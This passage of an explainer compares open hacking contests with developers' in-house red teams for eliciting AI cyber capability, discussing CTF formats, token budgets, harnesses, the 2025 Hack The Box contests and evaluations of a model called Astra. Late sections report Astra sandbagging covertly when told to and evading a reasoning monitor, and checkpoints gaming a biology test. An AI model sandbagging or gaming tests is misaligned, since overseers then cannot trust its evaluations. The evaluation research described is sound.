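# Open hacking competitions and in-house red teams as ways to find hidden AI cyber capability

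## Hidden ability and the two ways of looking for it

Offensive cybersecurity means breaking into computer systems by finding a weakness in a program or network and exploiting it to gain access. AI models now do parts of this work well enough that the large developers test new models for it before release. The results depend heavily on the tools, instructions and time that the testers give the model, so a model can be much more capable than its first tests show.

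Much of this testing happens inside the companies. A developer's in-house red team, the staff who test what its models can do in an attacker's hands, gives a model hacking tasks and reports the results. Another approach is an open competition, in which an organiser sets hacking puzzles, offers prizes, and lets many independent teams compete to get the best performance out of AI models. Petrov and Volkov (2025) argued for this approach in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, after their organisation, Palisade Research, hosted AI tracks at two hacking contests that spring. Such work has led to the claim that open competitions bring out hidden ability more fully, and at lower cost, than developers' own evaluations do.

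### What a hacking contest looks like

The competitions are capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. The organisers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, inside each challenge. A team that gets past the challenge's protections can read the flag and submit it for points. The string is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work, which makes the format convenient for testing software as well as people.

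*Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) describes picoCTF 2019, a two-week contest for human players that Carnegie Mellon University ran with 124 challenges. The challenges covered six categories: general skills, cryptography, forensics (recovering information from files and traces), reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), binary exploitation (taking over a program through flaws such as bad memory handling) and web exploitation. Speed decided the order of teams that solved everything. One of the harder challenges, worth 500 of the 34,201 points on offer, gave players a program and two library files. Players had to write a single byte past the end of a block of memory, use that to make the program release the same block twice, and then take control of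 the program.

Of the 46,052 teams that registered for picoCTF, only 18,201 were active, meaning they solved at least one challenge. The meaning of a "top ten per cent" rank in a CTF therefore depends on whether it counts all registered teams or only active ones.

picoCTF is a Jeopardy-style contest, so called after the television quiz with its board of separately priced questions. In an attack-and-defence contest, by contrast, each team runs its own copy of the same live services. It patches its own copy while breaking into everyone else's, and the organisers plant fresh flags every few minutes, so a break-in pays only for as long as the hole stays open. Jeopardy-style puzzles are easier to hand to an AI model one at a time, but they leave out the opponent. They also leave out some of the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026),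 a report from an industry body of large AI developers, points out that a model in a CTF has explicit instructions to pursue a particular objective, which a real attacker often lacks. Some testers therefore also use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps, although ranges too may have no defenders in them.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

To solve a web challenge, a model must send requests to a vulnerable website on another machine and read the replies. A language model cannot do this alone because it only produces text. It needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness turns the model's text into commands, runs them, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. If the developer designed the harness only for puzzles with local files, the model cannot reach the other machine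 and will fail every web challenge, however much it knows about websites. Petrov and Volkov report that one of their own harnesses had this fault.

With a network connection added, the same model might solve the challenge at once. The skill was already there as latent capability, which is what a model could do with good tools and prompting but has not yet been shown to do. Adding the connection is an example of elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and picking the best, improving the harness, or having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. According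 to research that AISI cites, such methods can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that solves a challenge has shown that it can, and later failures don't change that. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that solutions to some CTF challenges are public, so a model may have seen them in training. If a model fails, the cause may be the model, the harness, the budget or bad luck.

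How much ability a test reveals depends heavily on its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers cap this budget mainly to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap used to do little harm because older models soon got stuck anyway. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the typical ones. About 8% of the AISI tasks in that study were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. A tester who ran only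 the smaller budget would miss that gain.

The same holds for longer attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested completed its cyber range "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI proposes testing at many token budgets and plotting score against budget. While the curve is still rising, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Once it flattens, the tester has better reason to think the model has reached its limit, at least with that harness.

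Even a flat curve can mislead, because agents (models that act through a harness) sometimes stop too early. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that agents working on known software flaws often stopped with budget left, after declaring further progress impossible. Some achieved more when the harness prompted them to continue, but the gains shrank as the runs went on, so persistence alone did not solve the problem.

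Luck can easily hide an ability. If a model solves a certain challenge in one attempt out of twenty, a single attempt will miss the ability 95% of the time. Ten independent attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. It takes 59 to bring the chance of a complete miss below 5%, and a patient attacker with a modest budget can make that many.

Developers know all this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that protection must cover more than the abilities testers have demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how much more.

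To conclude that attackers could not do something because its own testers could not, a developer has to assume that the testers were at least as good at using the model as the attackers would be. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the tester as a stand-in for a user who builds a harness around the model for a dangerous task. The stand-in has to be at least as dangerous as that user, or the test puts no limit on the risk. Much of the disagreement about in-house teams and open contests is about which supplies the better stand-in.

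### Who does the testing

In-house red teams have the closest access. They can work on a model months before its public release, and on an unrestricted version without the public model's refusals and filters. Commissioned evaluators, such as AISI and Irregular, are outside firms or state institutes that test a model by arrangement with its developer. How much they can learn depends on the terms, which range from sending prompts to the finished product, as any customer can, to inspecting the model's internal workings. OpenAI's framework commits the company to bringing in third parties when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". For Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, the company planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations assess the cyber capabilities before release, according to Help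 Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Independent researchers don't need such an arrangement. Kang and colleagues, who work at two South Korean universities, used a published set of tasks and two models that anyone can download. They chose their own question and did not answer to any developer, but such researchers can study only what is already available to them.

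In an open competition, the organiser chooses the tasks, sets the rules and offers an elicitation bounty, a prize for showing higher AI performance on a set task. The teams bring their own models, harnesses and ideas. Petrov and Volkov call this approach crowdsourced elicitation. Its appeal is that the result does not depend on any single team's assumptions about how to use a model.

The same people turn up in more than one of these roles. Palisade entered its own agents in the contest it organised, and a team from a frontier AI developer also competed. Cuevas and colleagues mention that the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook all run CTFs to recruit, so a contest player one year may be on a red team the next. Insiders and outsiders therefore differ in who picks their tasks, which version of the model they get and who pays for their hours, but they are not two separate populations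 with different levels of skill.

### Why an underestimate matters

The large developers have committed on paper to act on what the tests find. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a safety framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold back. The thresholds vary in wording but mostly concern whether a model can enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an entire attack with no human involved.

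OpenAI's safety framework sets two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. These definitions date from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the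 framework by August 2026.

An underestimate could pass through this procedure unnoticed. OpenAI's staff run automated evaluations, each with an indicative threshold set in advance, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the scores fall below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. A fault as simple as a missing network connection could therefore lead to a release with too little protection. The framework calls for testing with the best harness available to reduce this risk. The group can also order a deeper investigation, including work by outside experts, but someone must first suspect that the score is too low.

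OpenAI made the same judgement under uncertainty with Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. After more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had classified as Critical. In the meantime, OpenAI had tightened its controls without waiting for proof, which is a sensible way to treat a lower bound on capability. It could do so because the early results were already strong, a warning it would not have had if its testers had elicited the model's abilities badly.

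Developers also can't count on finding hidden capabilities before release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, says that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only once a system is in use. Overestimating a model's abilities can also do harm, because defenders use many of the same skills as attackers, and needless restrictions keep a useful tool from the people who patch systems.

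### The claim under test

Petrov and Volkov set out to explore open contests as an alternative to in-house work, and conclude that such contests may be an effective complement to it, "a fast, low-cost way to uncover overlooked capabilities". It is a stronger claim that contests uncover capabilities at lower cost and more fully than in-house evaluation does, and its two parts need different evidence.

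"More cheaply" means with less money and labour for each new piece of information about what a model can do. The claim has no definite meaning unless we specify whose money and labour we are counting. A prize fund may cost the organiser little while the competing teams put in hundreds of hours that appear in nobody's accounts, and a developer's evaluation may look expensive mainly because the developer pays its staff.

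"More fully" can refer to depth or coverage, which are easily confused. Depth is whether the contest gets higher performance from the same model on a given set of tasks than the in-house team did. Testing this would require both groups to attempt identical tasks with the same model and comparable budgets. Coverage is the range of offensive abilities that anyone tests at all. A contest could push models to the limit on twenty cryptography puzzles and reveal nothing about whether they can move through a company's network. An in-house team might try every stage of an attack but give each one too small a budget. Depth and coverage also draw on the same resources. If each doubling of the token budget adds only the same few points to the success rate, as AISI found, then testing one task intensively soon uses up tokens that could have gone to a first look at several others.

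## The 2025 competitions behind the argument

Petrov and Volkov drew their evidence from two contests held in March 2025 on the platform of Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises and competitions. In both, AI agents and human teams worked on the same challenges at the same time. Palisade organised the first, AI vs. Humans, to compare the two groups directly. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, was Hack The Box's largest event of the year, and Palisade hosted a track for AI teams within it.

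### AI vs. Humans

The first contest ran for 48 hours, from 14 to 16 March, with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. To make it easy for AI teams to enter, Palisade chose cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles that an agent could solve without a network connection. It set the difficulty so that one of its own older agents would solve about half of the challenges. CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, gave the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium".

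By Palisade's count, six AI teams entered seven agents. Most of them did far better than the organiser had planned for.

| Agent | Entered by | Challenges solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company | 19 |
| Claude Code agent | Palisade | 19 |
| FCT | A frontier AI developer | 19 |
| Three other agents | Three outside teams, including one called Imperturbable | 19 for one agent, 18 or fewer for the other two |
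| Older agent | Palisade | 14 |

CAI, the fastest of the agents that scored 19, is a harness that divides the work among specialised agents. These run commands on a Linux machine and hand tasks to one another, and a human operator can interrupt them at any point. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe the entry in *CAI* as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision. They also report that well-timed human help raised success rates in their own benchmarks, particularly on complex cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges, the two categories in this contest. CAI's score is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model does alone, but this hardly matters for judging what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker can step in too.

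Palisade's Claude Code agent took much less work to build, because Palisade used Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells for its Claude models, off the shelf.

CAI finished 20th overall. Petrov and Volkov describe this as the top 5%, which is correct for the roughly 400 registered teams, but most of those never solved a challenge. Among the 160 or so that did, 20th place is about the top 13%. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so 20th was the highest possible place for CAI, which solved 19.

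Speed decided the order among teams with equal scores, and the agents did well on speed. A graph from the study, included in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, shows the median of the three best agents rising almost together with the median of the ten best human teams. The strength of the human teams is hard to judge. The event did not count toward CTFtime's ranking, but some experienced players took part, including one who had played for several internationally ranked teams.

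Every AI team failed on the same challenge, which only about 14% of the participating human teams solved, according to Anthropic. Hack The Box published two guesses at the reason, neither confirmed at the time. Players may have had to run a program and copy out the contents of its memory, or the program's code may have been too heavily scrambled for a language model to follow. The first guess would explain the failure only if the agents never ran code, and CAI, at least, could run it. The agents couldn't solve this challenge, but the contest results don't show whether the models or their harnesses were at fault.

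### Cyber Apocalypse

The second contest, Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, began five days later and ran from 21 to 26 March. It was much larger, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 teams of up to 20 people. It was open to both beginners and advanced players, and its categories included the two from the first event as well as web exploitation, binary exploitation, forensics and hardware. About two thirds of the challenges required players to interact with an external machine, but most of the agents had been built to work on local files.

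Only two AI teams took part. CAI solved 20 challenges. Palisade entered three agents of its own, which solved 5, 3 and 2.

CAI finished 859th, close to the top 10% of registered teams and in the top 21% of active ones. That rank depends heavily on when its operators stopped it. After three hours CAI was 22nd, with 30 of the contest's 77 flags (some challenges had more than one). Alias Robotics then switched it off, as it had after three hours in the first event, and hundreds of human teams overtook it over the following days. CAI ran for little more than 2% of the 128-hour contest, which is too short to tell where it would have stopped making progress.

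CAI had captured at most 19 flags in its three hours at AI vs. Humans. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its better result at Cyber Apocalypse to harness upgrades they made between the two events. The upgrades may well have helped, but Cyber Apocalypse also offered almost four times as many flags, so the comparison doesn't show how much they helped.

### The one-hour estimate

Contests also record how long people take to solve each challenge. Most AI benchmarks lack this data, and hiring people to supply it is expensive. Petrov and Volkov used these times to express the agents' ability in terms of how long the same work takes people, using a method from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

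The method starts with two facts about each challenge: how long it typically took the humans who solved it, and whether an AI agent solved it. A statistician then fits a curve that gives the probability of an AI solution for any length of human time. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, sets out the underlying formula, which comes from the theory of exam design:

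p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here p is the probability of success, θ is the ability of the model and β is the difficulty of the task. The number a controls how sharply p falls as tasks become harder. METR's contribution was to measure difficulty by the time a human needs for the task. When difficulty equals ability, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The human time at that difficulty is the model's 50% time horizon.

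Petrov and Volkov conclude that AI agents can reliably solve challenges that take a median CTF participant an hour or less. A related graph for Cyber Apocalypse uses the times of the top 1% of human teams instead. According to The Decoder, the challenges range from about five minutes to 40 hours of human time, and the curve crosses 50% at 1.3 hours.

"Reliably" overstates the result if it rests on a 50% horizon, because an agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks it solves four times out of five are shorter, and how much shorter depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two human measures also seem inconsistent. A median participant should need longer than a top team for the same challenge, so the horizon should be longer when measured in median participants' time, but it is shorter. One possible explanation is that times come only from people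 who solved the challenge. On hard challenges these are mostly strong players, which lowers the apparent human time.

Other features of the contest probably made the estimate too low. CAI, which supplied most of the AI solutions in Cyber Apocalypse, ran for only three hours before its operators switched it off. Palisade's agents had trouble with challenges that required a network connection, whatever their difficulty. The data don't show why an agent left a challenge unsolved, so the curve treats all of these as failures of ability.

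Peters, a software engineer who funded the work himself, applied the same method in mid-2025 to 552 tasks from five collections, including three sets of CTF challenges. He found that the best models then available had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, less than a tenth of the figure for Cyber Apocalypse. His models had one attempt at each task and, on the CTF challenges, only 15 or 25 tool calls (steps in which a model runs a command or uses another tool). The contest teams had no such limit and had built or adapted their harnesses for the purpose.

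Better elicitation may not explain the whole difference, because Peters also measured his tasks against much faster people. He anchored his human times to "first bloods", the times of the first team in the world to solve each challenge, and estimated most of the rest with help from an AI model. A task that the winning team finished in six minutes might take a typical participant an hour. Some of his other choices worked in the opposite direction. He thought it nearly certain that the models had seen many of the tasks in training, which would have raised their scores. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much of the gap came from the contest teams' effort.

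In any case, Petrov and Volkov's estimate only describes AI capability in spring 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method with ten professional security experts. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens, succeed half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models did significantly better than that trend. Petrov and Volkov's work still shows that an ordinary contest can produce, as a by-product, the data on human solving times that such measurements need.

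### From the scores to elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov begin their argument for open contests with earlier underestimates of AI hacking ability. Researchers had published low scores for AI models on hacking benchmarks, and other teams then raised those scores sharply by changing the set-up. If one group of testers can miss so much, a developer's staff might too. An open contest gives many groups a reason to try, and the sponsor pays only for the best results. At both events in March 2025, the AI teams did much better than the organiser had expected, for a few thousand dollars in prizes. Petrov and Volkov infer from this that open contests may effectively complement in-house work.

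They propose elicitation bounties as a standing practice for three groups. Governments could use them to keep up with what AI models can do without waiting for developers to report it. Developers could use them to check whether their own staff had missed something. Organisers of existing hacking contests could open a track for AI teams, as Hack The Box did, and would already have the challenges, scoring system and human players.

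AISI, a government body, had tried something similar a few months earlier. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding* (Wang, Arbeid and colleagues) announced that AISI would pay outsiders for two kinds of work: new tests of dangerous autonomous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and harnesses that improved a model's performance on planning, execution and coding tasks. Applicants had until 30 November 2024 to submit a design, and those whose proposed tests went forward received £2,000 for computing costs. AISI's staff then decided the final payments, based largely on the development time required and how well the work met their criteria.

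That programme was closer to ordinary purchasing than to a prize. AISI chose which proposals to support before anyone had built anything, and it planned to buy or license the harnesses for its own later tests. In a contest, an unknown team with an odd idea can show that it works by capturing the flag, without anyone's prior approval. However, the sponsor mostly gets a score, not a harness it can run on next year's model.

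### How much did the outsiders add?

The AI teams beat Palisade's expectations, but Palisade may simply have misjudged how hard the challenges were. Showing that outsiders brought out hidden ability requires comparing their results with the organiser's own results on the same challenges.

In AI vs. Humans, Palisade aimed for a difficulty level at which its older agent would solve about 10 of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, and the winning score was 19. Palisade's existing harness could therefore already solve four of the nine challenges between the planned score and the winning score. The other five are a large improvement over the older agent. If Palisade had tested only that agent, it would have estimated that 70% of the challenges were solvable, when at least 95% were.

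However, Palisade's Claude Code agent made the same improvement. It solved 19 challenges with a tool that anyone could buy, and no outside team solved more. Every agent failed on the one remaining challenge, so the outside teams solved nothing that the organiser's own agent had missed. CAI's greater speed decided the prize, but it didn't show that AI could solve more challenges.

The contest was too easy to separate the best agents, so a better harness could have done almost nothing to raise their scores. Anthropic staff entered Claude in seven competitions in the first half of 2025. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans. In April it solved none in either PlaidCTF or the qualifying round for the DEF CON contest, two of the hardest events of the year. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved none. A contest of intermediate difficulty would have been a much better test of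 whether independent teams can get more out of a model than the organiser can.

The top scores may also owe more to a shared model than to the teams' ingenuity. Claude Code is made for Anthropic's models, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their own Hack The Box exercises that spring because it had performed best in their tests. If they also used it in the contest, at least two of the four agents that scored 19 ran on models from the same company. Those two agents tied despite having very different harnesses and despite the hundreds of hours CAI's builders had put in, which suggests that the model mattered more than the engineering around it on fairly easy offline puzzles.

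### A developer's own team in the crowd

The entry listed as FCT makes it even harder to compare outsiders with in-house teams. Petrov and Volkov identify it only as a team from a frontier AI laboratory. It finished 30th overall and third among the seven agents they list. Anthropic reports that Claude finished 30th in the same event, with 19 challenges solved, and fourth among eight AI teams. The two AI rankings would agree if Petrov and Volkov's list left out one AI team that finished higher.

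FCT was therefore probably Anthropic, although neither organisation says so in its published account. Anthropic openly describes its participation, so that fact doesn't depend on this inference. Keane Lucas of its Frontier Red Team spoke about the project at the DEF CON hacker conference that August. The summary of his talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, lists both the Hack The Box event and Palisade among its references.

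The crowd whose results Petrov and Volkov offer as an alternative to in-house work thus included an in-house red team. Its entry, Claude, also provides the closest thing in either contest to a direct comparison between a developer's staff and outsiders. Claude and CAI tied at 19. CAI finished ten places higher, but the researcher running Claude was moving into a new flat and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would otherwise have finished 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. This does not quite agree with the official ranking, which puts CAI 20th.

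The tie is weak evidence about developers' normal in-house evaluations. Anthropic's entry was a side project that ran largely unattended. A developer deciding whether to release a model would presumably give its testers more time and computing power, and perhaps an unrestricted version of the model. No developer ran its internal evaluation on these 20 challenges, or on the 62 in Cyber Apocalypse, with the models the contest teams used. Petrov and Volkov's results therefore cannot show that a contest gets more from a model than an internal evaluation does.

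Anthropic's account does support the more modest claim that contests are a useful addition. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that Claude's success surprised even the company's own red team. If so, its staff learned something from public competitions that their other tests had not shown. Anthropic lists several reasons a contest might do this. The challenges are new, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training. Human teams, from schoolchildren to professionals, provide a comparison. The event also ends within days, too soon to retrain the model, so the result reflects what the model could already do.

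Anthropic's own staff did the elicitation, and the contest supplied fresh tasks and human opponents, so none of these advantages came from the crowd's work on AI agents. A developer could get them without an elicitation bounty by quietly entering ordinary hacking contests, as Anthropic did. Justifying bounties requires evidence that outside teams find something the staff would have missed.

### The stronger result in the second contest

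Cyber Apocalypse provides better evidence of that kind. Palisade's best agent solved 5 challenges, so if Palisade had relied on its own agents, it would have reported that AI could solve 8% of the challenges in a major contest. CAI, an outside team's agent, solved 20 in three hours while its harness was still being improved, which showed that AI could solve at least 32%. Unlike in the first contest, the challenges were hard enough for a better agent to pull clearly ahead.

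The likely reason for the gap is that one of Palisade's harnesses had no network connection. Most of the challenges involved external machines, so this would account for many of the failures. Palisade specialises in this kind of work, had designed the AI track and had done as well as anybody the week before, so even a skilled team can evidently overlook a problem that a second team avoids.

But one team supplied the whole improvement, and we can't estimate from a single case how often an outsider would do so. If Alias Robotics had not entered, the AI track would have had only Palisade's three agents, and the contest would have uncovered nothing that the organiser didn't already have. We also can't infer from Palisade's result what a large developer would have scored. A developer's staff who had already connected their harness to a network might have matched CAI, or overtaken it after the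 three hours were up.

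## What in-house teams do and what only they can test

We have to rely on the reports that developers publish with their models to see what their own staff can do. OpenAI, for example, published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing Astra. The system card describes the tests behind OpenAI's decision to classify the model as Critical.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

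A developer first has to decide which version of a model to test. It saves successive versions, called checkpoints, during training, and can run each with or without refusals and filters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before adding any safeguards, to find the model's maximum capability, and again afterwards, to see how much of that capability the safeguards block. They also test shortly before release, in case late training has made the model more capable.

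Late changes to a model can affect its cyber capability considerably. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could not complete a cyber range called "Cooling Tower". AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A contest team cannot choose which checkpoint to test and has to use the one the developer sells.

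In-house teams also choose the tasks. OpenAI retired its in-house collection of CTF challenges because models now scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. It instead used four public benchmarks and two of its own, most built around flaws in real software. ExploitBench, for example, has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

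Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly relied on memory. On one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published V8 flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of tasks from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Developers have to make or buy new tasks, which contests normally provide.

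Only an insider would think of some tasks. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench consists of 22 CTF-style challenges based on the kinds of software the company runs internally. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Nearly all the flaws involved were unknown to the public, so OpenAI withheld the names of the software while it reported the flaws. For the same reason, it could hardly have given the challenges to entrants in an open competition.

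For the most demanding tests, OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They used the standard harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that each take on part of the work). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. This rule suits OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it means the tests don't measure what a skilled person and a model can do together. A contest that lets people intervene, as CAI's operators could, may come closer to measuring that.

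OpenAI allowed several attempts at many of the tasks. On ExploitBench, it made five attempts per flaw and gave credit for progress in any of them. On SRE-Bench, a set of 262 reverse-engineering challenges, it reported results for a single attempt and for the best of four, and Astra solved 99.2% with four attempts. On ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, OpenAI capped tokens but set no time limit, and it plotted success against tokens used, much as AISI recommends.

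In the expert-led tests, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on the browser, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

### Checking the results

A high score can be misleading. On ExploitGym, a model has to capture a flag, and a second AI model checks that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. SEC-Bench Pro covers 183 flaws in two browser engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used, so it added an agent that reads each run and traces the cause. Reading transcripts also exposed a fault in one of OpenAI's biology tests. Some checkpoints had inferred how many correct answers to look for from the name of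 a setting in the test environment, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

Failures are harder to check because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does make in-house teams' access to the model's full reasoning less of an advantage over contest teams.

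Finally, OpenAI compares the evidence with the thresholds in its safety framework. For biology, it sets an indicative score for each test, often based on how well human experts do. For cyber, it considered whether the results of the benchmarks and expert-led tests, taken together, met the Critical definition. One of the two ways to meet that definition is to break into many hardened systems. The expert-led attacks that OpenAI describes targeted only one browser and one operating system, so the company had to judge how far those results would generalise.

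The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, recommends this kind of overall judgement because a single evaluation will rarely be conclusive. It also acknowledges that the right combination of evidence is unclear and that developers have no standard methods of elicitation. A company could therefore follow this voluntary advice and still elicit a model's abilities poorly. OpenAI has committed to outside testing, but it also has discretion, since the company itself decides when a release warrants such testing.

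### A commissioned evaluation of the same model

Irregular, the firm that had worked with AISI on token budgets, also tested Astra before its release. It had done similar work for Anthropic in 2025, under the name Pattern Labs. According to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), those tests ranged from single CTF challenges to simulated networks. Claude Opus 4 had become better at changing its approach when something failed, but it still struggled to stick to long plans when it met unexpected obstacles.

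Irregular plans its tests around a list of skills, which in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* runs from gathering information about a target to staying hidden after a break-in. Contest organisers can choose puzzles for other reasons. Palisade, for example, wanted to make entry easy for AI teams.

The largest set of tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is FrontierCyber. Each challenge gives a model a security objective on current software or hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones (39% against 30% for Astra), so Irregular's difficulty predictions were a poor guide to which challenges these models would fail.

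Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts reported complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine with one of the browser's main protections switched off. The targets differed, and the time and computing power may have differed too, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's staff were better at elicitation. However, the evidence closest to the Critical threshold came from inside the company, and OpenAI would have had a weaker case for classifying Astra as Critical if it had relied on Irregular's results alone.

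Commissioned evaluators may also see less of the model than in-house staff do. When AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated attacks. Missing summaries make it harder for a tester to work out why a run failed and whether a better harness would have helped.

### What insiders have and the public lacks

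OpenAI's biology tests show that refusals can distort a measurement enough to change whether a model passes a threshold. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere in between.

A developer can avoid this problem by testing an unrestricted version. For some of its biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" model, which is meant to answer requests that the ordinary model would refuse. This version is not always stronger. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score. An in-house team can test both models and use the higher score, but the public has access only to the restricted one.

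Insiders can also fine-tune the model, or give it a short round of extra training, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the ways to bring out a model's full cyber capability. A developer could train a model on a few hundred solved hacking tasks and see whether abilities appear that no prompt had revealed. But developers may not make full use of this option. OpenAI acknowledges that fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its own tests of Astra did.

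How much this matters depends on who might do the training. Ordinary users of a model that runs on its developer's servers can't retrain it unless the developer offers that as a service. The result matters much more if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it for download. Outside teams can fine-tune downloadable models themselves, so a contest using those models might match or exceed the in-house effort.

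Budgets also differ. On its harder CTF tasks, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. On its cyber ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so ten runs on one range could use a billion. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit. A contest team that pays for its own tokens and hopes for a share of a few thousand dollars has little reason to spend that much. Many teams together could still spend a lot, however, and they would spread it across different approaches.

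### When refusals get in the way

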